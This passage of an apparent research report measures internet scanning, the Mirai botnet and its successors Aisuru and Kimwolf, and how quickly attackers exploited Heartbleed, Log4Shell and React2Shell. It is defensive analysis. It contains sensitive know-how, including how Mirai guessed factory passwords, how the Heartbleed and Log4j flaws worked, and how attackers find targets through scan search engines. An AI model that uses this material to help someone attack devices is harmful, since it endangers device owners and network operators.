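The sources of scanning are just as unstable. Researchers divided the internet into blocks of 65,536 addresses and found that, in more than half of them, the amount of scanning typically at least doubled or halved from one week to the next. Anyone who studies scanning for only a month can therefore mistake one operator's project for a trend.

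Merit's archive goes back further. In *Merit Network Telescope*, Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) found a slight upward trend from 2006 to 2024 and about twice as many traffic peaks a year from 2020. But the archive doesn't yield a dependable growth rate, because the telescope's address space shrank by 60% in 2018 and more than 28,000 hourly files are missing.

Telescope figures for 2025 and early 2026 show no sudden rise. Japan's national communications research institute, NICT (2025), recorded 686.2 billion packets at about 290,000 unused addresses in 2024. The 2025 total was about 701 billion, up 2.2% and the highest since NICT's observations began in 2005. NICT warns that these totals count packets reaching its telescope, not attacks on Japan.

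Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, runs separate sensors at home and abroad. Its *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (2026) shows a gradual rise in traffic from October. Its *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) shows that traffic dipped in February and was back near January's level in March.

Novotný's *Turris News*, a set of slides from the Czech domain registry, reports 3.1 billion incidents over IPv4 in the third quarter of 2025, up 87% from the previous quarter. This looks very different from the other sources, but the data come from Turris devices in ordinary use, and an "incident" is not the same unit as a telescope packet. Scanning also varies so much from week to week that a change over one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

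Any increase in scanning from AI agents up to March 2026 was too small to stand out in the Japanese data. Perhaps few agents were attacking anything, or the ones that were found their targets by means other than scanning.

### Who is scanning

About half of the scanning that telescopes record comes from organisations that scan openly, mostly security companies. Koursiounis analysed telescope traffic from June 2023 and February 2024, about 10 billion packets in each month, and matched the sources to 44 known scanning organisations in the first month and 40 in the second. These organisations made up 0.36% and 0.62% of sources but sent 51.3% and 50.9% of the traffic. Seven to ten of them sent nearly all of that share.

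*Have you SYN me?* reports a lower share, with 0.16% of sources sending 33% of packets. The two studies used different lists, and the ten-year figure includes years when these organisations scanned less. Onyphe, a search engine for exposed machines, scanned less than half of all ports in 2023 and every port in 2024. Home internet connections made up 55% of sources but sent only 23% of packets.

In January 2014, the busiest source at Merit's telescope sent an estimated 97 billion probes across the internet. It belonged to Shadowserver, a non-profit that looks for misconfigured servers. Traffic remains very concentrated. In a ten-day sample from Merit's telescope in January 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that 392 addresses had sent 81% of the packets.

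A telescope's packet count therefore depends at least as much on how much security companies choose to scan as on how much attackers do. If the ten largest companies doubled their scanning, total traffic would rise by about half without any additional attacks. Subtracting known scanners helps, but the remaining traffic isn't all hostile, because lists of known scanners include only organisations that can be identified. Counting source addresses instead of packets keeps a few huge scanners from dominating the total, but it gives most of the weight to home connections, whose addresses keep changing.

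### Looking up targets instead

An attacker can also use scans that someone else has run. Shodan has published searchable scan results since 2009, and Censys since 2015. Censys now sends 26.5 million probes a second, enough to reach each public address about every two and a half minutes. It records what software each service runs, often with the version. When a flaw becomes public, someone with access can search for the affected product and get a list of targets within seconds.

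Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, tested how complete and current such lists are. Most of them work for Censys, so the company is partly evaluating itself. They put 100 decoys online and found that Censys took 12.3 hours on average to discover them, compared with 76.5 hours for Shodan. They estimate that Censys lists 98% of services on the ten most common ports and 62% across all ports. The coverage across all ports is more useful to an attacker, because scanning every port on the internet from a single server takes years.

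A fresh sweep still finds new machines sooner, in 44 minutes rather than 12 hours. Outdated listings can also waste an attacker's time. In the same evaluation, 92% of Censys's listings were still live, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 10% of those from ZoomEye, a Chinese competitor.

Censys tries to keep attackers out by restricting data on vulnerabilities and industrial control systems and by reviewing researchers' applications. Some malicious users have still applied to the research programme to find vulnerable systems. An attacker Censys rejects can also try a competitor.

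Nobody seems to know how many attackers find targets through these search engines. The best evidence is the small decoy experiment by Izhikevich and colleagues. Durumeric and colleagues also say that attackers use the search engines, but they rely largely on the same experiment, so they add little independent support. Search engines would suit AI agents well because a single query returns a structured list of targets.

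### Does more scanning mean more break-ins?

The most direct evidence that scanning leads to break-ins comes from February 2011, when the Sality botnet scanned the whole IPv4 internet. In *How Dangerous Is Internet Scanning?*, Raftopoulos, Glatz and colleagues used traffic records and intrusion detection alerts to track what happened next on a university network. About 2% of the scanned machines replied. Attacks on those machines followed, and the researchers estimate that 8% of the machines that replied were eventually compromised, at least 142 in all, or roughly one for every 600 machines scanned.

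So scanning can be dangerous, but multiplying that rate by the later growth in packets would be a mistake. The rate comes from one network and one botnet whose operators were looking for machines to attack, whereas about half of today's packets come from organisations that only want to list machines.

Repeated scanning also has sharply diminishing returns. The first sweep finds nearly every machine that answers, and a sweep the next day finds only what has changed. A new machine already receives its first unsolicited traffic within seconds, so doubling the scanning would make that traffic arrive seconds sooner at most. Much of the extra scanning isn't aimed at the ports with the most services. *Have you SYN me?* checked every port on 100,000 random addresses and found almost no correlation (0.047) between how many services use a port and how many scans target it.

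A proper test would need a long record of both scans and compromises on the same machines, and there doesn't appear to be one. Until there is, trends in scanning are weak evidence of trends in break-ins. In the Sality case, a second sweep would have found mostly the same 2% of machines. An attacker who wanted more victims would have done better to raise the 8%, and an agent that can rewrite a failed exploit might help with that.

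## Mirai and the botnets of household devices

In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of home routers, security cameras and video recorders by logging in with factory-set passwords, without needing a software flaw. Its creators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a victim so much traffic that it can no longer serve its users. They published the source code two months after the first infections, so the record also shows what happened once anyone could run the same attack.

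*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, is the main account of the outbreak. It combines seven months of data from Merit's network telescope with data from honeypots, device censuses and victims' logs.

### How Mirai took over a device

An infected device sent connection requests to random IPv4 addresses on ports 23 and 2323, which home equipment often uses for Telnet. Like ZMap, Mirai's scanner kept no record of individual probes. If a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. As soon as a pair worked, Mirai sent it and the device's address to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the version of Mirai built for it.

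The new copy of Mirai deleted its own file, so restarting the device removed the infection. It also disguised its name, shut down the device's remote-login service, and killed rival malware. It then probed for more victims while it waited for attack orders from a control server.

This method spread slowly. If a device accepted just one of the 62 pairs, a visit that tried ten of them would fail about five times in six. In the worms' growth equation, that has the same effect as probing at a sixth of the speed. The devices were also weak, and most sent less than 250 bytes of probes a second, about 1/6,000 of what a machine infected with Slammer sent.

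### How fast it grew and how large it got

Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single address at an American hosting company. About 40 minutes after that scan ended, hundreds of devices started probing at once.

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, first minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
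| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The table shows that the botnet reached 11,000 devices in ten minutes, then grew less than sixfold over the rest of the first 20 hours, doubling about every eight hours. The opening scan had probably given Mirai's creators a list of victims to infect all at once, much as Witty's author had a head start. Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, which appears to be an average that assumes steady growth from a single device, since sixteen doublings of 75 minutes take exactly 20 hours and turn one device into 65,536. Using 75 minutes as a base rate would greatly underestimate growth in the first ten minutes and greatly overestimate it for the rest of the day.

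The counts are fairly solid. Mirai put the target's address into a field of each probe that normally holds a random number. About 86 packets out of the 370 billion at the telescope should have matched this pattern by chance, but 116.2 billion did. They came from 55.4 million addresses, over 90 times the number of devices active at the peak, because devices' addresses changed over time, which had also inflated Code Red's count. The researchers therefore counted only devices that were scanning at the start of each hour.

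A census of exposed devices would have been a poor forecast of where Mirai would spread. On 21 September 2016, Brazil had 15.0% of the infected devices, Colombia 14.0% and Vietnam 12.5%. Before the outbreak, China had 22.5% of the world's Telnet devices and Colombia had 1.7%, but China had only 6.5% of the infections. A Telnet device in Colombia was therefore about 28 times as likely to have Mirai as one in China, presumably because of the models that local internet providers gave their customers. One provider, Telefónica Colombia, had 11.9% of all infections.

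Most of the devices the researchers could identify were routers, cameras and video recorders, and Dahua, Huawei and ZTE were among the most common makers. They could identify under a third of the responses they collected, so the exact breakdown is unknown.

### A protection racket for Minecraft servers

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman wrote Mirai. Jha and White ran a company that sold DDoS protection to people hosting servers for the game Minecraft. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they attacked servers to sell their owners protection, and also rented out attack time. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, identified the main author in January 2017. All three later pleaded guilty.

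On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit Krebs's site, one of its best-known victims, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks recorded against the site since 2012, and the site was offline for nearly four days. Bursztein (2017) recounts in *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet* that the French hosting company OVH reported attacks above one terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second.

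The attack on Dyn on 21 October did the most visible damage. Dyn ran the servers that translate website names into addresses for many large companies, so Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others became hard to reach. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services, and most of the other companies affected seem to have been bystanders. The Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet attacked Xbox and other gaming services that day.

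Most victims were much smaller. Between 27 September 2016 and the end of February 2017, a decoy bot run by Akamai monitored the control servers and recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Lonestar Cell, a Liberian mobile operator, was attacked most often (616 times), followed by a Brazilian company hosting Minecraft servers (318 times). The targets also included a Russian cooking blog. About half of the targets were in the United States, although most of the infected devices were elsewhere.

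### After the code came out

On 30 September 2016, one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on the website Hackforums. Until then, essentially only one Mirai botnet had existed. By the end of February 2017, researchers had found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests dozens of operators, though one person could have run several groups.

By mid-October, two copies had outgrown the original botnet, according to the researchers' estimates. The researchers estimated each botnet's size from how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up its control servers. One of the two copies attacked Dyn three weeks after the release.

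Operators mostly changed the password list. The published code contained 46 different passwords, and the variants together used 371. Some operators also removed the US Department of Defense from the list of networks Mirai avoided. These changes made little difference. The most successful botnet, measured by lookups, showed no sign of development, and one whose operator kept adding passwords ranked 19th out of 33.

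A new flaw made much more difference. On 26 November some variants began to attack port 7547, which internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. On certain models an attacker could run commands through this port without a password. Infections rose to 600,000 within days, many of them in European networks where Mirai had been rare. About 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections. The company soon updated its routers remotely, and by 10 December the European networks had fallen back down the rankings of infected networks.

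Publishing the code seems mostly to have divided the existing infections among more people, rather than created more. The total number of infected devices stayed roughly within its old range of 200,000 to 300,000 for eight weeks after the release, while the original botnet shrank and the new ones grew. The operators were competing for the same devices, and they also attacked each other. Of the 484 control servers that issued attack commands, 47 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

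The effect of the code's release is hard to isolate. It came just after the attack on Krebs, when network operators had started paying attention, and the total might have fallen in October without the release. The release also contributed to the November jump, because having more people working on the code made it more likely that someone would add an exploit for a new flaw. No one can say whether the number of attacks rose, because Akamai's decoy started only three days before the code came out.

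Still, it is probably the best evidence of what releasing attack code does, and it suggests that the number of operators grows within weeks while the number of compromised machines may not. Anyone who publishes an agentic offensive framework should therefore expect many new users, but those users will add few victims if they all attack the same easy machines. They would add many more if agents could routinely do what one variant's author did in November 2016 and find a way to compromise a new class of machine.

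### Mirai in recent scanning

Mirai sent 31% of the packets that Merit's network telescope recorded between July 2016 and February 2017. Koursiounis found Mirai's fingerprint in only 1 to 1.5% of telescope traffic in June 2023 and February 2024.

Mirai looks far larger when counted by source addresses, as one would expect of a botnet of cameras. In June 2023, 48.2% of source addresses sent at least one packet with Mirai's mark, compared with just under 20% in February 2024.

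The true share of packets may be higher, because Koursiounis's thesis probably used a telescope on a network that blocks Telnet. Koursiounis's supervisor, Harm Griffioen, used that telescope for a ten-year study. At Merit, where Telnet traffic does arrive, Ismail and colleagues found the Telnet ports 23 and 2323 among the five most targeted in January 2025. Other botnets also guess Telnet passwords, so that traffic is not necessarily all from Mirai.

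People are still building on Mirai's code. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the security company Fortinet, describes a botnet active since July 2026 that combines Mirai's attack code with exploits for flaws dating from 2007 to 2025. Most such botnets are probably small. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports that FlyLegit had about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September. FlyLegit spreads through weak Telnet passwords and old flaws, including one in routers from 2018.

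### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The largest device botnets of 2025 and 2026 were Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf. Aisuru appeared in 2024 and also descends from Mirai's code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) estimated that it had about 300,000 devices in October 2025, nearly the same number as Mirai had on the day it attacked Krebs. Aisuru's main targets, internet providers that host Minecraft servers, were also similar to Mirai's. One man who admitted helping to develop and market Aisuru, but denied taking part in its attacks, also sells DDoS protection.

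On 6 October 2025, however, Aisuru's operators sent 29.6 terabits a second at a test server, 48 times the traffic of the attack on Krebs. If every device took part on both occasions, the average one sent about 2 megabits a second in 2016 and 99 in 2025. This comparison is rough because the operators may have used other botnets too, and Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports that Aisuru included rented cloud machines, which have much faster connections than cameras. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting data from the network operator Arelion, gives a higher count of over 500,000 devices. Even with that count, most of the growth in traffic came from faster connections rather than more compromised devices. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* puts the record at 31.4 terabits a second.

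Kimwolf, which Aisuru's operators used their botnet to start in October 2025, was a bigger change because it infected Android television boxes behind home routers, where an ordinary scan can't reach them. It got in through residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* counted 1.8 million infected devices. The business had also shifted from attacks toward relaying traffic, which accounted for over 96% of Kimwolf's commands, according to CyberInsider. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Aisuru's operators also moved into renting out devices as proxies, and that companies collecting web data for AI projects create much of the demand.

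In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers that controlled the botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf and two smaller ones, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four at over three million devices in total. Akamai estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf alone have between one and four million, so these counts are rough.

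Counts of attacks are less reliable. The Justice Department attributes more than 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf over its whole life, whereas CyberInsider reports 1.7 billion in three days of November 2025, so the two can't be counting the same thing. Aisuru issued over 200,000 commands in total, or roughly 400 a day. For all the Mirai botnets it tracked in 2016 and 2017, Akamai recorded 64,000 commands, or just over 400 a day, which fell to 98 a day once it merged repeated commands. Aisuru was therefore about as active as those botnets combined by the first count, and four times as active by the second.

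### What limited the botnets

Restarting an infected device cleaned it only temporarily. If 300,000 infected devices each sent five probes a second, roughly the typical rate, a given address would be probed about every 44 minutes. If one probe in six succeeded, a restarted device would stay clean for about four and a half hours. Reinfection is now faster. Roland Dobbins of the security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that a cleaned device usually gets infected again within minutes of going back online. Some newer malware, such as FlyLegit, also survives a restart.

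Competition between botnets limited the size of each one but not the total number of infected devices, because a botnet that locked its rivals out of a device still left that device infected.

Arrests have mostly moved infected devices from one botnet to another. When prosecutors charged the alleged operator of a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, Aisuru's operators took over many of its devices. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that devices from a botnet taken down that month were attacking for new operators within days. Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* describes a Mirai derivative that is still running after American authorities disrupted it through the courts in 2024.

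The March 2026 operation looks like a partial success. Only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers survived it, and in May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. But Censys found that within four months the number of known Aisuru servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation, although the list comes from volunteers and the increase may partly reflect more reporting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had already noted that other botnets were copying Kimwolf's method of spreading and competing for the same devices. Nokia, which monitors traffic for network operators and helped with the takedown, says that Kimwolf is inactive but has split into more than 20 competing botnets. It also estimates that the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks on a given day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million over a year. The takedown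 can't explain all of that rise, since earlier Nokia slides (2026) already show an increase to five million.

Very large attacks also continued. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) gives 219 attacks above one terabit a second in the last quarter of 2025, 130 in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the operation. It is unclear how many of the 805 came from household devices. Cloudflare (2026) says attackers were shifting from botnet floods to reflection, in which they trick other people's servers into sending the traffic, but the most common type in its data is the DNS flood, which it describes as coming from a botnet. Attacks this large are a small minority, since almost 97% of the network attacks Cloudflare blocked in that half-year stayed below 500 megabits a second.

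The supply of vulnerable devices seems to have been the main limit on Mirai's size. Mirai levelled off within weeks because it ran short of devices that would accept its passwords, and it grew again only when somebody added a new way to infect devices. It shrank when owners of large networks acted. Telefónica Colombia, the worst-affected network, lost 98.5% of its infections between September 2016 and February 2017. Telefónica Colombia, Claro and a Vietnamese provider together accounted for 30% of the worldwide decline.

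Kimwolf increased the potential size of botnets by reaching devices behind home routers. Nokia estimates that the older kind of botnet peaked at about a million active devices, and that 100 to 200 million devices behind routers are now open to attack. Nokia sells DDoS protection and treats its numbers as provisional. If they are even roughly right, botnet sizes up to 2024 are a poor guide to how large future botnets could become.

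## The race to exploit newly disclosed flaws

Mirai's second surge came from a new flaw. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gains tens of thousands of entries, called CVEs, every year. Attackers can learn which flaws to try from the same announcements that owners use to decide what to patch.

Fairly good records exist for three of the most serious flaws. The source counts below come from different instruments, so they don't show that the number of attackers has grown.

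| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | React2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 7 April 2014 | 10 December 2021 | 3 December 2025 |
| First known attempt | 21.5 hours later | 9 days earlier | within hours |
| Sources counted | 692 in three weeks | 2,023 in two months | 8,163 in five weeks |
| Still unpatched | 3.1% of popular encrypted sites after eight weeks | perhaps 125,000 servers after two years | over 77,000 addresses after a few days |

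### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that much of the web used for encryption. OpenSSL let a visitor check that a connection was alive by sending a short message for the server to repeat. The visitor also stated the message's length, but the server didn't verify it. Someone who sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000 got the letter back, followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private encryption key.

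In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues searched stored traffic from three American research networks and a decoy in Amazon's cloud. They found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure. The first came 21 hours and 29 minutes afterward, from a machine at the University of Latvia that tried 13 computers. They counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources by the end of April.

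Two public services that tested servers for the flaw made 67% of those attempts from only 45 sources, less than 7% of the total. Some of the remaining attempts came from university researchers. Only seven sources got data out of a real server, in 103 attempts on 12 machines.

Owners of popular sites patched quickly. All but five of the 100 most visited websites were safe after 22 hours. Among the million most popular sites, somewhere between 24% and 55% of those using encryption were vulnerable at the start, and about 11% after two days. Progress then slowed, and the share hardly changed between late April and early June. An attacker who had a working exploit in the first hour would therefore have found two to five times as many vulnerable popular sites as one who started two days later. After the first two weeks, an attacker who waited a few more weeks would have found almost as many vulnerable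 sites as one who started right away.

Across the whole internet, patching depended on a few large companies, as it did with Mirai. Ten networks held over half of the vulnerable web servers. When some of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the share of encrypted web servers with the flaw fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Reminders also helped. Durumeric and colleagues emailed half of the network operators who still had vulnerable machines, and eight days later 39.5% of those operators had started patching, compared with 26.8% of those not yet contacted.

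Patching didn't undo any earlier theft. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to write log entries. Until December 2021, it treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch code from another server and run it. An attacker could put that text wherever a program was likely to log it, such as the field that identifies a visitor's web browser.

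Attackers began exploiting the Log4j flaw before its public announcement on 10 December. A developer proposed a fix in Log4j's public code repository on 30 November. Cloudflare traced the first exploit to 1 December, and Cisco found one from 2 December. The timing suggests that somebody worked out the flaw from the fix, but nobody has shown this.

In *The Race to the Vulnerable*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022) recorded the scanning with four small network telescopes that answer incoming connections. The first scan reached their American telescope at 11 p.m. UTC on 9 December, from a source they classed as malicious. Their European telescopes recorded no scans until 16 hours later, when a security company began scanning. Botnets, including Mirai variants, were using the flaw within a day of the announcement.

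The four telescopes recorded 2,023 sources in two months. Only 384 of them reached both continents, and 1,516 appeared only at the American telescope. A researcher using only the European telescopes would have counted 507.

Log4Shell traffic is very hard to divide between researchers and attackers. Both send text that makes a vulnerable server contact another machine. The researcher's machine only records the contact, while the attacker's sends back malicious code. Hiesgen and colleagues relied mainly on classifications from GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanners, and found that scanning from known benign sources fell off within weeks while malicious scanning continued. But they couldn't classify a single Russian address behind one of the largest surges. For five days the American network telescope recorded more than 30,000 Log4Shell attempts a day, and that address sent 76% of them. Counting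 it as an attacker rather than a researcher would greatly change the split.

A few machines also dominated the later years. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, counted 704,407 attempts from 5,404 sources at 209 Indian addresses between December 2021 and October 2025. More than half of the attempts came in 2023, and six addresses in Poland sent about 95% of that year's total. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of interest in Log4Shell, since it peaked over a year after disclosure only because a handful of machines had been left running.

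Log4Shell has no patching curve like Heartbleed's because no single test finds every vulnerable machine. Log4j is built into thousands of other programs, each of which may log different things. Singh and colleagues repeat a press estimate that about 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023.

### React2Shell

React is a widely used tool for building websites. On 3 December 2025 Meta disclosed that one part of it, React Server Components, let anyone run code on a server by sending a single web request, without logging in. Patches came out the same day.

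Accounts of the first attack differ by up to two days. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of disclosure. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-55182* puts the first attack at less than 48 hours after disclosure, and SecurityWeek puts it at about two days. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) dates the first attempt to 00:25 UTC on 5 December.

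Most of these accounts are probably right, because they count different things. Many early attackers used code that didn't work. The Record reports that Amazon's researchers saw one attacker make 116 attempts in an hour with several versions of its code. According to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a working exploit was public by 21:30 UTC on 4 December. The Indian telescope recorded its first attempt three hours later. Singh and colleagues counted only requests that contained three specific traces of a working exploit, so they may have missed the failed attempts. Attackers started within hours, but most seem to have needed about a day and someone else's code to have a chance of succeeding.

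Source counts differ even more. In the first days after disclosure, Bitsight's decoys recorded 65 sources, while GreyNoise's *React2Shell Update* (2026) gives 362 by 8 December. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of all websites, averaged 3,598 sources an hour. GreyNoise's total had reached 8,163 by 7 January 2026, with 8.1 million attempts. Traffic was again concentrated in a few sources, with two of 1,083 addresses sending 56% of it in the week to 2 February (GreyNoise, 2026).

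None of these companies cleanly separates researchers from attackers in its figures. By 11 December Cloudflare's filters had caught 582 million suspicious requests, but several of the most common labels on those requests named a security company's scanner or a corporate security team. Labels are easy to fake, and attackers use the same free scanners. Many attackers also start the way a careful researcher would, by making the server multiply two numbers to check whether the exploit works.

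There is little evidence on how attackers find targets, but Cloudflare also reports that groups it links to Asia used internet-wide search services to find React sites, filtered the results by country and excluded Chinese addresses.

Information on patching is sparse. ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025) reports more than 77,000 unpatched addresses on 8 December and at least 30 compromised organisations. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Worldwide are Zeroing In on React2Shell Vulnerability* (2025) cites a count of more than 50 affected organisations. Both organisation counts are minimums, but Cloudflare's count of requests is still around ten million times larger.

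Owners who waited could be hit more than once. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes one victim that several attackers broke into within a short time. Jones's *React2Shell Reflections* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace's new decoy recorded activity within two minutes.

### How many flaws attackers use

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and React2Shell are famous because they were so unusual. Attackers never use the great majority of CVEs, as far as anyone knows.

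The best-known research on this comes from the developers of EPSS, a public scoring system that estimates each CVE's chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. They train it on features such as whether exploit code is public, and on exploitation attempts that security companies' sensors have recorded. They have put the share of published CVEs with any recorded exploitation at roughly 5% to 6%.

Lists of exploited flaws give lower figures. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, keeps one of the longest lists. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, which implies about 35,000 new CVEs. For the same half-year, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 exploited flaws on its own list and 82 on the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity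 agency. Those counts equal about 0.7% and 0.2% of the same 35,000 CVEs.

The answer varies about sixfold depending on the list, and the EPSS figure is several times higher again, partly because EPSS research covers exploitation over many years. The lists also have different standards. CISA, for example, adds a flaw only if owners can take a clear action to address it.

A reasonable starting forecast is a 5% chance that anyone ever tries to exploit a given flaw, but the chance of a serious campaign is far lower.

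### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. The most quoted series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018. Mandiant's earlier reports put the average at 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. The newest figure, in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, is minus seven days.

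VulnCheck's figures are completely different. Garrity reports a median of 120 days from CVE publication in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share of flaws attackers used on or before publication day rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. That share then fell back to 23.4%.

The figures of minus seven and 80 can both be right, because one is a mean and the other a median, they start from different dates, and the two companies track different flaws. A few attacks that went unnoticed for months can also pull a mean down sharply. If attackers use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though owners had ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws. Google Cloud's negative mean therefore doesn't show that its conclusion, that attackers routinely strike before a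 patch exists, is correct, though it may be.

The first known use of a flaw is only the first that somebody noticed. Network telescopes first recorded Log4Shell attacks on 9 December, but Cloudflare's records show attacks more than a week earlier. In October 2026 CJ Moses of Amazon reported that the company had found, in its decoy records, an attempt to exploit another flaw, PHP2Shell, four days before its disclosure. Such discoveries always shorten the measured time to exploit, so attackers will appear faster as more companies keep these records.

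### How the median can fall by itself

Time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers used and leaves out the other 95% or so. The median can therefore fall sharply even when the risk from a given flaw has not changed.

Suppose that of every 1,000 flaws published, attackers first use 20 after ten days and another 30 after two years, and never touch the rest. Each flaw then has a 5% chance of being exploited. Now suppose the number of flaws published each year doubles and stays at that level.

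| | Before | First year after doubling | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| First used after ten days | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| First used after two years | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Median time to exploit | two years | ten days | two years |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of those published | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |

In the first year after the number of disclosed flaws doubles, the number exploited quickly also doubles, but the slow cases still come from the smaller, older set of flaws. The median time to exploitation therefore drops from two years to ten days before rising again, even though attackers are no faster and each flaw's chance of being exploited stays at 5%. The ratio in the last row is also misleading, because it dips while that chance stays the same.

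VulnCheck's figures have the same pattern. CVE publications rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the median time to exploit fell by a third from its 2025 level, and the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show where the change in the median came from.

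| CVE publication to first known use | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% of the 2025 flaws to 39% of the 2026 ones. The median fell instead because old flaws made up less of the list and flaws a few months old made up more. A growing supply of recent flaws would cause this shift, but so would attackers getting to the slower cases sooner, and the two can't be told apart from these figures.

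The chance that attackers will use a new CVE soon after it appears, which is the number that matters to owners, seems to have fallen. Garrity counts about 200 CVEs that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in earlier periods. With 45% more CVEs than in the previous half-year, the chance for each one fell by roughly 30%. Evidence of exploitation often turns up late, so the real fall may be smaller.

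By contrast, Rapid7 (2026) found 146 exploited flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Severe flaws may have become riskier even as the average flaw became safer, or Rapid7 may have had more evidence.

### Which products attackers return to

Website software accounted for a third of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's list for early 2026. Most were in plugins for WordPress, the most popular program for running websites, though Drupal and Ghost also appear. Another large group was in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, remote-access gateways and routers. Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, SonicWall and D-Link all had newly exploited flaws in those six months. These products are fairly obvious targets because they have to be reachable from the internet to do their job.

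The WordPress share also depends on who reports exploitation. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect WordPress sites, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to a large increase in the CVE numbers that these companies and WPScan assign to plugins. Most other software has no such company watching it as closely.

The list includes 28 flaws in AI products, which are a newer target. Attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, stole login credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

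### How much of this is due to AI

There is little evidence that AI has shortened the time to exploit. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average, from 63 days to five, had happened by 2023, before language models were much use for writing exploits. Exploitation could already be fast in 2004, when the Witty worm appeared a day after the patch.

AI has increased the amount of exploit code, but much of it is bad. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs issued in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Bad code can slow attackers down if they waste the first day trying it.

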